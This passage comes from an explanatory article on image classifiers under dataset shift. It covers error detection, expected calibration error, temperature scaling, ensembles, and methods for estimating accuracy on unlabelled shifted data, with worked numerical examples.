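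Neither score predicts errors well on the hardest photographs. On ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50's confidence separated its correct answers from its errors with an AUROC of 55.4%, compared with 55.6% for CANARY. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because its photographs are ones that other ResNet-50s got wrong. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method cannot detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class.

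Error detection seems to have more room for improvement in image-text models such as CLIP. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) fitted a bell curve to the image features of each class and averaged the resulting score with the softmax probability. On five datasets, this method's AUROC for detecting errors was 4% to 23% higher than that of the next best method, and it outperformed the other methods with as few as ten training images per class.

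Unlike CANARY, this method keeps the main directions of variation and discards the rest. One possible reason both work is that CLIP compares images with text and has no classification layer trained on the labelled photographs. CLIP's softmax score may therefore lack information about how the images of a class vary, whereas an ordinary classifier's score already contains it.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

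A good ranking doesn't tell an engineer where to put the threshold. For that, it helps if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups by confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

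Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70%, and 60% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

A classifier can be well calibrated without being more confident in its correct predictions than in its errors. If it ignored the image and always gave each class a probability equal to its overall frequency, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be the same for every image and could not be used to tell errors from correct predictions.

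The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a temperature T, as ODIN does. With T = 2, the logits (4, 1, 0) give a top probability of 74% instead of 94%. Engineers choose T using labelled validation data, so the scaling corrects the overconfidence the network shows on those data.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether temperature scaling still works after a shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and applied 16 types of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling worked well under weak distortions, but its calibration error rose considerably under strong ones, though it was still better than no correction.

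Ensembles performed best. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. When the copies' predictions for a distorted image differ, the average is less confident than the individual predictions. Five copies gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a network did not give the same improvement under moderate or strong distortion, so the ensemble's extra size does not explain its advantage.

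Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real shifts, so *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports on 420 models trained on eight tasks with more realistic changes, such as new scanners for mammograms and new camera locations for wildlife. Models that started from large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both before and after the shift. Ensembles again improved calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models gave the best results. Recent methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily much better than simple ones.

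For single models, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the calibration data. This probably works by making the correction more cautious. But Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on ordinary data. A hospital that adjusts its classifier for a possible change of scanner may therefore get less accurate probabilities while it still uses the old one.

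### Estimating accuracy without labels

Classifiers tend to become overconfident under shift, so their average confidence on new images is usually higher than their accuracy. If they stayed calibrated, the two would be equal, and researchers could measure the drop in accuracy without labels.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy by counting confident predictions instead of averaging their probabilities. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of its labelled validation images. An engineer finds the confidence threshold that 80% of those images exceed, say 0.6. If only 65% of the unlabelled images from a new hospital exceed 0.6, the estimated accuracy there is 65%. The method only needs the number of predictions above the threshold to keep matching the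 number of correct predictions after the shift, even if they aren't the same predictions.

Garg and colleagues report that their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The tests covered corrupted images, rebuilt test sets and new subgroups within the trained classes. For example, an earlier method's error of 12 percentage points would fall to between 3 and 6.

Another approach compares networks with each other. Baek and colleagues observed in 2022 that when networks' accuracy on shifted data follows a straight line against their ordinary accuracy, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the two datasets follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can run several networks on both sets of images, fit a line to their agreement rates, and use it to estimate shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. If the line has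 a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of −0.3 on the Φ⁻¹ scale, a network with 80% ordinary accuracy should score about 69% on the shifted images. As a partial check, the engineer can see whether the agreement rates lie on a line. If they don't, the accuracies probably don't either, and the engineer should not trust the estimate.

Both methods can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a new hospital uses a stricter definition of pneumonia. Its X-rays could look exactly like the old ones, so every network would produce the same outputs, but some answers that used to be correct would now be wrong. No calculation based only on the images and outputs can detect this.

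Networks that share a shortcut can also remain confident and keep agreeing while their accuracy falls, for example if they all rely on a metal token that means something different at the new hospital. Average thresholded confidence also has trouble with new classes, because it counts a confident answer about an unknown object as correct.

A small labelled sample avoids these problems. If a doctor labels 200 randomly chosen X-rays from the new hospital and the classifier gets 70% of them right, its accuracy there is 70%, give or take about six percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.
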